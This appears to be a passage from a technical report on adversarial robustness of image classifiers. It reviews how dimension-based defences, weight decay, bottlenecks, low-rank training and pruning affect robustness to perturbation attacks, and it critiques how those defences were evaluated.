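The estimate can also rise for reasons that have little to do with dimension. A batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains about ten from each class, so an image's 20 nearest neighbours usually include images from other classes. Near the output, where images of a class cluster together, a normal image might have ten neighbours at distance 0.1 and ten at distance 1, which gives an estimate of 0.9. An image between clusters might have ten neighbours at 0.7 and ten at 1, which gives 5.6, about six times as high, even if the data around both images has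 the same dimension.

Ma and colleagues tested an adaptive attack designed to lower the LID score and fool the classifier at the same time. When the detector used a single layer, the attack failed on 100% of MNIST images, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images. When the detector used all layers, the attack always failed.

Such high failure rates should have been a warning that the attack's search had probably got stuck. The attack penalised large perturbations but set no hard limit on them, so in principle it could have turned any image into an ordinary photograph of another class, which a usable detector must normally accept.

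In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, including the LID detector. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking caused by the defence's own design, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. With the LID defence, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 5% at a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255), while Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47% at the same limit.

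Ma and colleagues had presented the detector as a proof of concept and acknowledged that their attacks used default settings. The 5% figure rules out the detector as a defence at that limit. It shows that attackers can find adversarial images for which the reported difference in LID scores doesn't protect the network, but not that the difference was an error.

### Four checks for a dimension-based defence

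These cases suggest four checks for the methods in the rest of this report.

- Run adaptive attacks on the complete system, including any projection or detector. One failed attempt is not enough. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked a detector based on random dropout, it still caught 60% of their images. After they changed the attack's loss function, 98% of attacks succeeded.
- Run an attack that needs no gradients. It should not do better than a gradient-based attack with full access to the network. Athalye and colleagues add that random sampling of 100,000 or more points within the limit should not find adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none, and that single-step attacks should not beat iterative ones.
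- Raise the perturbation limit, as in the test for gradient masking. Attack success should climb steadily on its way to 100%.
- Compare the defended network with an ordinary one of at least equal clean accuracy, using a standard architecture. The PCA defence passed a comparison with its own undefended version and failed this one.

For a detector, the comparison must also include false alarms. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the share of attacks caught when the detector rejects 1% of clean inputs, a figure that an AUC does not give.

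### Sparse PCA in 2025

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) replaces ordinary PCA in the projection defence with sparse PCA. Each ordinary principal component is a weighted sum of nearly all pixels. Sparse PCA forces most of those weights to zero, and in the MNIST experiments each component kept about 5% of them, or 39 pixels. The second dataset was greyscale CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and frogs. On both datasets, a small fully connected network classified each image from its 100 to 200 components.

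Sparse PCA did clearly better than ordinary PCA against attacks with an L∞ limit. On MNIST with a limit of 0.1, accuracy under a single-step attack stayed above 95% with sparse components and dropped below 80% with ordinary ones. At 0.2, accuracy was about 70% with sparse components and close to chance with ordinary ones. The gap was wider under iterative attacks, and the airplane and frog images showed a similar pattern. Both versions had the same number of components, so the difference cannot be explained by sparse PCA using fewer dimensions. Keeping more components slightly reduced robustness in both.

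The theoretical argument concerns a linear classifier with weights u on top of a projection W. An attacker who can change each pixel by ε can shift the score by at most ε‖Wᵀu‖₁, so the prediction is safe if the margin exceeds that amount. Sparse components can lower this maximum, but the argument doesn't guarantee that they will. The absolute weights of a component of length 1 add up to 28 if it is spread evenly over 784 pixels, and to only 6.2 if it is spread evenly over 39. But the classifier combines at least 100 components. With 39 pixels each, 100 components contain 3,900 weights, about five per pixel, so the combined vector Wᵀu may still cover the whole image.

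The argument fails for L₂ attacks. Steunou and colleagues say that sparsity also lowers the bound on L₂ sensitivity, which depends on the most that W can lengthen a perturbation. Ordinary principal components have length 1 and are perpendicular, so W never lengthens a perturbation. Sparse components also have length 1 but may not be perpendicular, which can only raise the maximum. They did measure an advantage for sparse components under L₂ attacks, mainly on the airplane and frog images. However, they tested L₂ lengths only up to 0.20, and the undefended network of Bhagoji and colleagues still classified about a third of digits correctly at a length of 1.0.

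The study passes the first check reasonably well. The projection is linear and differentiable, and the attacks had full access to the classifier's gradients, so a special attack was hardly necessary. The study also ran the gradient-free Square Attack with 5,000 queries per image. Sparse PCA had only a slight advantage under that attack, which could mean that gradient-based attacks work less well on the sparse version, or that Square Attack is a weaker test of both versions.

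The third check is incomplete. Accuracy fell as the perturbation limit rose, but the limits tested stopped at 0.20, well short of the 0.5 at which any classifier must fail. The fourth check is the most serious omission. The comparison between sparse and ordinary PCA is fair because their clean accuracy was nearly the same, but Steunou and colleagues tested no network without a projection, so we don't know whether sparse PCA beats the plain convolutional network that outperformed ordinary PCA in 2017.

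## Training experiments with weight decay, bottlenecks and low-rank weights

Weight decay, bottlenecks and low-rank layers reduce dimension inside the network, whereas a projection removes directions before the image enters it. There are theoretical reasons to expect reducing dimension inside the network to both help and harm robustness. Melamed and colleagues' theorem on two-layer ReLU networks suggests that weight decay removes sensitivity to directions in which the data never vary. But when a network has to keep the same information in fewer dimensions, some of it must overlap, and an attacker can exploit the overlap.

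### How weight decay and rank limits lower the dimension

A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, which scales the input by a fixed factor along each of a set of perpendicular directions. These factors are the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and the number of non-zero ones is the rank r of W. The layer's output before the nonlinearity varies in at most r directions.

The direct way to limit the rank is to replace the weight matrix W with a product of two thin matrices. A 512 × 512 layer has 262,144 weights. Replacing it with a 512 × 50 matrix times a 50 × 512 matrix limits the rank to at most 50 and reduces the number of weights by about 80%, to 51,200.

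Weight decay lowers the rank less directly. For a single matrix with singular values σᵢ, the penalty on the squared weights equals (λ/2)Σσᵢ². Its gradient with respect to σᵢ is λσᵢ, which shrinks to zero as σᵢ does, so any direction that lowers the loss at all keeps a nonzero singular value. With two consecutive linear layers, the penalty on a direction transmitted with total strength s is smallest when each layer contributes √s, and it then equals (λ/2)(s + s) = λs. The gradient with respect to s is λ, however small s is. A direction that lowers the loss by less than λ per unit of strength therefore disappears, and the representation between the two layers loses a dimension.

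This argument is only a rough guide to real networks, which have nonlinearities between their layers and are often trained with AdamW, an optimiser whose weight decay is not exactly an L₂ penalty.

### Superposition and interference

A network that runs short of dimensions can drop features or store them in overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies the second option and connects it to adversarial examples. In this picture, a layer's activations h are a sum of feature directions vᵢ of length 1, each multiplied by the strength aᵢ of its feature. Projecting h onto vⱼ reads out feature j:

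vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over i ≠ j

The sum is the interference from the other features. It would be zero if all the directions were perpendicular, but a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. The space can hold far more directions that are nearly perpendicular, and these cause little interference as long as few features are active at once.

Suppose every overlap vᵢ · vⱼ is either 0.04 or −0.04. On a natural input, five other active features of strength 1 would typically shift the readout by about 0.09, because their contributions have random signs and partly cancel. An attacker can shift it by 0.4 by changing 100 features by 0.1 each and matching the sign of each change to the sign of the overlap. As with image size, many small contributions add up when an attacker chooses their signs.

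Elhage and colleagues found that adversarial vulnerability in small models rose with the number of features stored per dimension. They hesitated to say how much of real networks' vulnerability this explains.

### The most effective perturbation

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derive the best attack on a classifier with a linear bottleneck. (This is the published version of the vision-transformer study mentioned in the comparison of activations.) An encoder matrix Wₑ maps the input x to h = Wₑx, and the score of class c is w_c · h. A perturbation δ therefore changes the lead of class k over class j by (w_k − w_j) · Wₑδ. For a fixed Euclidean length of δ, this is largest when

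δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

A small example in the appendix has three inputs and a two-dimensional bottleneck. Each input measures the evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network writes each class to the bottleneck and reads it back along the same direction. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1). Class 3 has (1, 1)/√2 in arrangement A and (1, −1)/√2 in arrangement B.

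According to the formula, the best perturbation for turning class 2 into class 1 is δ ∝ (1, −1, 0) in arrangement A and δ ∝ (1, −1, √2) in arrangement B. In arrangement B, the best way to confuse classes 1 and 2 therefore changes the evidence for class 3 more than the evidence for either of those classes.

If the evidence is (0.20, 0.50, 0.10), arrangement B gives scores of 0.27, 0.43 and −0.11, and the network correctly predicts class 2. A perturbation of length 0.08 along the formula's direction changes the evidence to (0.24, 0.46, 0.16) and the scores to 0.351, 0.349 and 0.001. The network now predicts class 1, although class 2 still has nearly twice as much evidence as class 1. With three perpendicular directions, each score would equal the evidence for its class, so this error could not happen.

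Arrangement A avoids this error because class 3 adds equally to the scores of the other two classes, but it assigns the original input to class 3 even without an attack. Both arrangements have rank 2, and Stevinson and colleagues use them to show that rank alone does not determine which attacks work.

### A synthetic task with and without compression

Stevinson and colleagues then trained networks on larger versions of this task. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing which class had the most evidence. When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any perturbation size they tried.

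With compression, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations PGD found were close to those the formula predicts. Their average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about zero for random directions. Sharing an arrangement also made attacks transfer between networks. Attacks made for one network fooled another 98% of the time when correlations in the data led the separately trained networks to nearly the same arrangement, but only 5% of the time when the inputs were independent and the arrangements differed.

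Robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.2 fell steeply as the compression increased:

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck of 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Bottleneck of 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Part of this fall may come from the number of classes, which grows along each row. The two networks with one class per dimension don't compress anything, yet the one with 5 classes scores 6.7 points lower than the one with 2. With more classes, the gap in evidence between the top two is probably smaller, so a perturbation more often changes the correct label itself. But compression clearly causes most of the fall in this task. When the number of classes is similar, robust accuracy is 11.1% with 8 classes in 2 dimensions and 87.2% with 10 classes in 5 dimensions.

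### Bottlenecks in vision transformers

The same effect is much harder to find in real image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers without adversarial training, using vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to patches of an image. They inserted a linear bottleneck of 2, 3, 5 or 10 units just before the ten class scores and attacked the networks with PGD at 2/255.

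| Units in the bottleneck | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Mean overlap of class directions | Correlation of attack with interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The last column gives the correlation between an attack's actual effect on the class scores and the effect predicted from interference. If an attack changes the classification from truck to car, the predicted effect on the score of any other class c is w_c · (w_car − w_truck). The correlation excludes truck and car because the attack's goal already determines whether their scores rise or fall.

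The correlation rises sharply as the bottleneck narrows. This fits the theory, but a narrow bottleneck would also produce a high correlation in a robust network. With a single-unit bottleneck, all ten scores would depend on one number, so to first order the correlation would be 1 for every successful attack, however hard it was to find. The correlation therefore describes the form of successful attacks and is weak evidence of how easily they succeed.

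Robust accuracy drops by only 2.3 points between the widest and the narrowest bottleneck, while clean accuracy drops by 31.5 points. Robust accuracy therefore rises from about 15% to 20% of clean accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues interpret these figures as evidence that the vulnerability does not simply reflect a loss of capacity, since accuracy on corrupted images falls along with clean accuracy while robust accuracy hardly changes.

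The figures count equally against the claim that interference between class directions causes most of the vulnerability. Ten directions spread as evenly as possible around zero have pairwise overlaps of −1/9, or 0.11 in absolute value. The class directions in the widest bottleneck come close to that, so they have almost no unnecessary overlap, yet the attack still defeats the network on most images. Removing the compression in the synthetic task removed every adversarial example, but nearly all of them remain here. Features in earlier layers may also interfere, but widening the final bottleneck cannot test that. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to create vulnerability, and say that other causes may dominate in some networks.

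A smaller perturbation limit would have made this experiment more informative, because robust accuracy at 2/255 is so low that differences between the networks are hard to detect. The drop in clean accuracy also depends on the architecture. For ResNet-50, narrowing the bottleneck from 10 units to 2 lowered clean accuracy only from 97.2% to 94.5%, while the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.80. Stevinson and colleagues do not report robust accuracy for those networks.

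### Weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0

They also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 without a bottleneck and varied the weight decay. The representation had 384 dimensions, and they defined its effective dimension as the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance.

| Weight decay | Effective dimension | Correlation of attack with interference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.14 |
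| 0.3 | 12 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 0.79 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 0.79 |

These values can't be compared directly with the usual 0.0005, because AdamW multiplies the decay by a smaller learning rate. At the study's peak rate of 0.001, a decay of 2.0 shrinks every weight by 0.2% per step, 40 times as fast as in the worked example for Melamed and colleagues' theorem. Even the lowest setting shrinks weights twice as fast as in that example.

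The table shows convincingly that weight decay reduces representation dimension. Ten evenly spread class directions need nine dimensions, so at a decay of 0.7 the network may have kept little information beyond each image's class. At 2.0, the representation has too few dimensions for that arrangement.

However, the last column shows a correlation, not robust accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues report neither robust nor clean accuracy for any of the weight-decay settings, in the main text or the appendices. They suggest that standard regularisation may inadvertently create vulnerability, but their bottleneck experiment is a reason not to infer this from the correlation, which rose there from 0.16 to 0.89 while robust accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. Heavy weight decay could have made these transformers slightly less robust, or more robust by removing leftover initial weights, as the theorem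 on two-layer networks predicts.

### Adversarial training and the number of stored features

Robustness may also affect superposition in turn. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested both directions of influence in a small model that compresses 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructs them. A stored feature has a weight vector of length about 1, and an ignored feature has one of length near 0, so the sum of the squared weights roughly counts the stored features. Dividing this sum by 20 gives the features per dimension.

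They controlled superposition through the data, since a model can store more features in overlapping directions when those features are rarely active. Over 30 models, vulnerability to L₂ attacks rose with the number of features per dimension. It dipped temporarily when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, so their arrangement matters as well as their number.

Adversarial training on an equal mix of clean and perturbed inputs lowered the number of features per dimension for the same data. In the most closely examined example, features interfered with each other about twice as much on average in the ordinary model as in the robust one. The robust models were often harder to attack than expected from their level of superposition.

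This could explain why robust networks can have lower-dimensional representations even though compression can do harm. Adversarial training may lower a representation's dimension because the network drops features, and the remaining ones then interfere less. A bottleneck reduces the dimensions while the task still requires the same features, so they interfere more. Elimadi's most robust language model, which had the lowest effective dimension and did worse at predicting years, may have dropped features. Nobody has yet counted features and dimensions together in a large network, so this remains a conjecture.

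For real networks, Gorton and Lewis have only indirect evidence. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations of ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet against L₂ perturbations of different sizes. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs each activation vector from a few features in a large learned dictionary. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no alternative hypothesis.

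Lower effective dimension could explain the autoencoder results. If activations varied in only 32 directions, 32 active features could rebuild them perfectly, no matter how many features shared those directions. Several of the earlier comparisons found lower-dimensional activations in robust networks, so the autoencoders may have been measuring this lower dimension.

Attacked images also activated more dictionary features than clean ones. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, whereas a single-step attack raised it only to 128. This fits the theory, because an attacker who exploits interference would have to activate many features at once. But the study didn't compare the attacks with random noise of the same size, and any unusual image might activate more features.

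### Why large singular values make a low-rank layer fragile

Low rank can also make a layer fragile, regardless of its features, by concentrating its weights in a few large singular values. Suppose a layer has width 400 and its squared weights add up to 400. If its singular values are all equal, each is 1 and no perturbation grows. If the same total is concentrated in four equal singular values, each is 10, and the layer makes a perturbation in the corresponding four directions ten times as long. Random noise has the same average squared length after either layer, so the concentration helps only an attacker who can choose the perturbation's direction.

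Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, prove a general version of this. If the k largest singular values account for all but a share ε of the total, then

σ₁ ≥ ‖W‖ · √( (1 − hε²) / k )

where h is the width and ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In the example, ‖W‖ is 20, k is 4 and ε is 0, so the bound gives exactly 10. This result is in the appendix. The main theorem gives an upper bound on σ₁, which cannot show that compression does any harm and is loose when k is small. In the same example it allows σ₁ to reach 100, although σ₁ can never exceed the Frobenius norm of 20.

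Amplifying a perturbation does no harm if the network amplifies the image as much. Barsbey and colleagues therefore measured how far an attack moved the representation relative to the representation's length. They trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, added a penalty on the sum of the singular values, and rescaled the weights at every step to keep the Frobenius norm constant. Larger penalties made the network easier to compress but sharply reduced its robust accuracy. Attacks also lined up more closely with the dominant singular directions and moved the representation further relative to its length.

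The CIFAR-10 experiments limited rank directly by factorising the layers of a fully connected network and a ResNet18. In both architectures, networks with lower rank had lower robust accuracy, both in absolute terms and as a share of clean accuracy. Robust accuracy was measured under L₂ attacks using an adaptive version of PGD, with a perturbation length of 0.125 for normally trained networks. The ResNet18 was trained with ordinary weight decay and no rescaling, so the artificial control of the norm in the MNIST experiment cannot be the only cause of the lower robustness at low rank.

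Barsbey and colleagues also tested adversarial training, making half of each training batch adversarial with perturbations limited to 8/255. In this test, they concentrated the network's weights in a few neurons instead of a few singular values. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy overall, but networks with more concentrated weights still did worse, by about the same relative amount as without it. The weakness also carried over when they trained a compressible ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, froze it, and fitted only a new final layer for CIFAR-10.

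Barsbey and colleagues compared networks with increasingly concentrated weights to networks with larger weights overall, whose Frobenius norm they fixed at increasingly high values. Both changes made ordinary attacks more successful, but only concentration also made the networks vulnerable to universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many different images. This makes sense if every image passes through the same few highly sensitive directions.

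The comparison is also relevant to weight decay, which keeps the norm down but tends to concentrate the remaining weight. Barsbey and colleagues used a penalty that shrinks whole rows of weights, without correcting for its effect on the norm. The smaller norm helped robustness, but the harm from concentration eventually outweighed this benefit and the networks became less robust. Ordinary weight decay concentrates weights less strongly, so its net effect on robustness may differ.

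### Controlling the condition number

In *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023) train low-rank layers without letting a few singular values dominate. They force the non-zero singular values to be nearly equal by controlling the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest non-zero one.

The condition number, the ratio of a layer's largest singular value to its smallest, matters because a layer can amplify a perturbation while it shrinks the input. Suppose a layer has singular values 10 and 0.1, so its condition number is 100. An input of length 1 in the weak direction and a perturbation of length 0.01 in the strong direction both come out with length 0.1, so the perturbation grows from 1% of the input's length to 100%. Over several layers, these ratios can multiply. Ignoring nonlinearities,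 four layers with a condition number of 10 allow a relative amplification of up to 10,000, while four with a condition number of 1.1 allow up to about 1.5.

Savostianova and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, using low-rank layers to cut the number of weights by 80%. The condition numbers of these layers grew sharply, while those of the full network grew only moderately. They attribute this to singular values becoming very large to compensate for the missing parameters.

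CondLR factors each weight matrix as W = USVᵀ, where U and V each have r perpendicular columns of length 1 and S is a small r × r matrix. The singular values of W are those of S, which take little computation to find.

1. Update U and V with their gradients, and make their columns perpendicular again.
2. Update S with its gradient.
3. Compute the singular values of S and their root mean square, s.
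4. Move any singular value outside the band from s − e to s + e to the nearest edge, where e = τs/(2 + τ).

The condition number after step 4 is at most 1 + τ. For example, singular values of 3, 1 and 0.2 have a condition number of 15 and a root mean square of 1.83. With τ = 0.1, the band runs from 1.74 to 1.92, so the values become 1.92, 1.74 and 1.74, and the condition number falls to 1.1.

The tests used a single-step attack (FGSM) with perturbations of up to 0.006 (about 1.5/255) on CIFAR-10 and up to 0.06 on MNIST. None of the networks were adversarially trained.

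| Training method | Weights removed | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, limit 0.006 | MNIST, clean | MNIST, limit 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full rank | 0% | 90.87% | 46.40% | 99.08% | 93.28% |
| Orthogonal weights, full rank | 0% | 89.65% | 45.08% | 98.72% | 94.97% |
| Plain low rank | 50% | 89.95% | 38.56% | 98.70% | 90.94% |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | 50% | 91.31% | 41.57% | 98.84% | 95.82% |
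| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 50% | 91.17% | 52.12% | 98.73% | 96.68% |
| Plain low rank | 80% | 88.06% | 32.34% | 98.39% | 86.87% |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | 80% | 90.54% | 42.37% | 98.81% | 95.05% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 80% | 90.63% | 37.60% | 98.77% | 94.77% |

Plain low-rank training lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.8 points with half the weights removed and by 14.1 points with 80% removed. Conditioning recovered much of this loss. The clearest benefit from a low-rank network in any of these experiments came at 50% compression with τ = 0.1, where the conditioned network had 5.7 points higher robust accuracy than the full one and slightly better clean accuracy.

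The condition number does not explain the whole pattern. If it did, τ = 0 would always be best, because it makes all the singular values equal. But on CIFAR-10, τ = 0 was 10.6 points worse than τ = 0.1 at 50% compression and 4.8 points better at 80%. The full-rank network with orthogonal weights, which also has a condition number of 1, was slightly less robust than the ordinary one. No version of CondLR matched the full network on CIFAR-10 at 80% compression. Conditioning helped consistently only on MNIST.

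The theory also has a gap, because the condition number leaves out the directions that a layer discards, and a low-rank layer discards most directions. If nearly all of an image lies in the discarded directions, the layer keeps little of it, and a small perturbation in the remaining directions can outweigh the part it keeps. The one-number classifier in the half-space example has a single singular value, so its condition number is 1, the best possible value, but it can still be very easy to fool.

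### Choosing a form of regularisation

For a network that has to be low-rank, conditioned training (CondLR) with about half the weights removed is the best-supported choice here. It barely reduces clean accuracy, but its 5.7-point advantage over a full network was measured with single-step attacks at about a fifth of the customary perturbation limit. These attacks are weak, and the advantage might disappear under PGD or AutoAttack. Savostianova and colleagues did not combine CondLR with adversarial training, partly because generating adversarial examples would use up much of the computation that low rank saves.

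For robustness at 8/255, adversarial training without strong compression is the safer option. If the network must also be small, Barsbey and colleagues recommend moderate pruning or rank reduction together with quantisation (storing each weight with fewer bits) or distillation (training a small network to imitate a large one). Narrow bottlenecks are a poor defence, since the two-unit bottleneck reduced the vision transformer's clean accuracy by 31.5 points without improving its robustness.

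Strong weight decay is still worth testing, because it is easy to test and there are theoretical arguments for and against it. A useful experiment would repeat the weight-decay series with and without adversarial training, and report clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack at each setting. It should also measure how much of each successful perturbation lies in directions where the images hardly vary. If Melamed and colleagues' explanation is right, this part must grow longer to fool the network as weight decay increases.

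## Training experiments with pruning

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero and keeps them there. Several experiments show that removing 90% of an adversarially trained network's weights usually lowers its robust accuracy by only a few points. The evidence on whether pruning makes a network more robust than the unpruned original is mixed, and very little of it concerns dimension.

### What pruning removes, and when

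Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so a network at 90% sparsity keeps a tenth of them. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, leaving scattered zeros that save little time without specialised hardware. Structured pruning removes whole filters, the sets of weights that each produce one channel of a convolutional layer's output, so the layer becomes smaller on any hardware.

*Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveys 26 methods for pruning a network while keeping it robust. Fifteen train a dense network, prune it, and then fine-tune the remaining weights. Six first search for a sparse subnetwork, and nearly all of these then train it from scratch. This approach is based on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a dense network contains sparse subnetworks that can match its accuracy when trained alone from their initial weights. The other five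 prune during training and can restore weights they removed. Some methods remove the same share of weights from every layer, while others let the share vary.

### Sparsity and dimension

A sparse layer can have full rank. In the earlier example of a 512 × 512 layer, a low-rank factorisation with 51,200 weights limited the rank to 50. If we instead keep 51,200 of the original weights at random, each output depends on about 100 inputs, and the rank is almost certainly 512. Even at 99% sparsity, only about three rows would be empty, and the rank would usually stay above 500. The layer's activations can therefore vary in nearly every direction.

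Structured pruning lowers the maximum dimension of a layer's activations by removing channels, but the actual dimension may not change. Leavitt and Morcos found that stronger adversarial training leaves more dead units, and removing a dead unit changes neither the network's output nor the directions in which its activations vary.

The confident region can also keep its dimension. In the earlier half-space example, pruning 3,072 equal weights down to one, and rescaling that one to keep the length of w, makes the score about 55 times less sensitive to an L∞ attack. Neither the dimension of the representation nor the number of free input directions changes. (The classifier may be no more robust in practice, since a single pixel says little about the class.)

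### HYDRA: choosing weights under attack

The simplest pruning method removes the weights with the smallest magnitude. This works well after ordinary training, but a small weight may matter for robustness. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses the adversarial loss to choose which weights to keep.

1. Train a dense network adversarially.
2. Give every weight a score proportional to the weight itself, rescaled within each layer.
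3. Freeze the weights. Run the network with only the k weights whose scores are largest in absolute value, attack it with PGD, and use the resulting loss to update all the scores.
4. After 20 passes through the training data, keep the k weights with the largest scores and delete the rest.
5. Fine-tune the remaining weights adversarially for 100 passes.

A weight is either in the network or out of it, and a small change in its score usually doesn't change which. In step 3, HYDRA therefore computes the gradient as if the weight's presence varied smoothly with its score. To first order, a score then grows when including its weight would lower the adversarial loss, so a weight that was left out can return.

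HYDRA's robust accuracy depends heavily on the starting scores. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10 at 99% sparsity, it reached 41.7% with the scores in step 2 and less than 37% with each of four random initialisations.

The results below are for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, under a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Network | Sparsity | HYDRA, clean | HYDRA, robust | Smallest weights removed, clean | Smallest weights removed, robust |
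|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0% | 82.7% | 51.9% | 82.7% | 51.9% |
| VGG16 | 90% | 80.5% | 49.5% | 78.8% | 47.7% |
| VGG16 | 95% | 78.9% | 48.7% | 76.7% | 45.2% |
| VGG16 | 99% | 73.2% | 41.7% | 63.2% | 34.1% |
| WRN-28-4 | 0% | 85.6% | 57.2% | 85.6% | 57.2% |
| WRN-28-4 | 90% | 83.7% | 55.2% | 82.8% | 53.8% |
| WRN-28-4 | 95% | 82.7% | 54.2% | 79.3% | 48.8% |
| WRN-28-4 | 99% | 75.6% | 47.3% | 66.6% | 36.1% |

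As sparsity rises, networks lose a larger fraction of their robust accuracy than of their clean accuracy, but not more percentage points. At 99% sparsity, both networks lose about 10 percentage points of each, which is about 12% of their clean accuracy and 17 to 20% of their robust accuracy. On ImageNet at 95% sparsity, a ResNet50 loses 22% of its clean accuracy and 33% of its robust accuracy.

Training a sparse network from scratch worked much worse, with VGG16 reaching only 24.6% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity. This fits Mądry and colleagues' observation that small networks are hard to train under PGD, and suggests that it is easier to find a robust solution in a large network and then prune it.

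Sehwag and colleagues also applied the scoring to a VGG16 with ordinary training, which had 95.0% clean accuracy and no robustness. They deleted half of its weights, left the others unchanged, and obtained a subnetwork with 43.5% robust accuracy. Choosing weights under attack is therefore a form of adversarial training. When a method of this kind improves robustness, the cause may be the choice of weights rather than the smaller number of them.

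### Moderate sparsity without adversarial training

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, claim that a moderately sparse network is more robust than the dense network it was pruned from. They trained networks in the ordinary way, then repeatedly removed the smallest third of the remaining weights and retrained.

For a linear classifier with two classes, they relate robustness to two ratios:

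L∞ robustness: w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖w‖₁

L₂ robustness: w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖w‖₂

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average correctly classified inputs of the two classes. For a given Euclidean length, a sparse w has a smaller L₁ norm, so sparsity can help against L∞ attacks as long as it preserves the separation between the classes. The second ratio is largest when w points along μ₊ − μ₋, and making w sparse usually moves it away from that direction. Consistent with this, sparse linear classifiers resisted L∞ attacks better in tests on MNIST, while their L₂ robustness stayed about the same or fell slightly.

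In nonlinear networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, moderate pruning improved robustness to both kinds of attack, until at some point further pruning reduced it. The decline could begin while clean accuracy was still high. Guo and colleagues also tested two heavily pruned MNIST networks from an earlier pruning study by two of the same researchers:

| Network | Sparsity | Accuracy under a single-step L∞ attack | Average L₂ perturbation needed |
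|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

Their theorem for nonlinear networks does not explain the gains. It bounds how fast the class scores can change with the input, and the bound falls as random pruning removes more weights. But in the proof, the bound falls only because pruning might switch off every unit in the last hidden layer. Suppose a layer has 100 units and 100 inputs, half of them active, and pruning removes 90% of the weights. A given unit then loses all its active inputs with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and all 100 units do so with probability of about 10⁻²²³. The theorem therefore predicts practically no benefit at moderate sparsity.

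Most of the attacks were also weak by current standards, and none of the networks were adversarially trained. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have almost no robust accuracy at 8/255, so a gain over them is still far from a usable defence.

### Robust overfitting

In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks partway through and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Researchers call this robust overfitting. In a typical case from *Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the robust accuracy of a dense ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 fell from 51.10% at its best checkpoint to 43.61% after 200 passes through the data. Its clean accuracy rose from 81.15% to 83.38% over the same period, so tracking clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

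Chen and colleagues suggest that a network with fewer weights is less able to overfit, and they test two ways of making the training sparse. Robust Bird trains a network normally for a few passes over the data, until the set of its largest weights stops changing much. It then removes the smaller weights and trains the remaining ones adversarially. Flying Bird starts adversarial training with a random set of connections. Every 2,000 updates, it removes the smallest weights and restores an equal number of missing connections with the largest gradients. A variant, Flying Bird+, also adjusts the sparsity, pruning more when the gap between training and test robustness keeps growing and restoring more weights when the validation loss stops improving.

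The comparison includes small dense networks with the same number of weights as the sparse ones. Robust accuracy is under 20-step PGD.

| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | Robust, best checkpoint | Robust, end of training | Clean, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 51.10% | 43.61% | 81.15% |
| Flying Bird+, 80% sparse | 51.70% | 47.51% | 80.74% |
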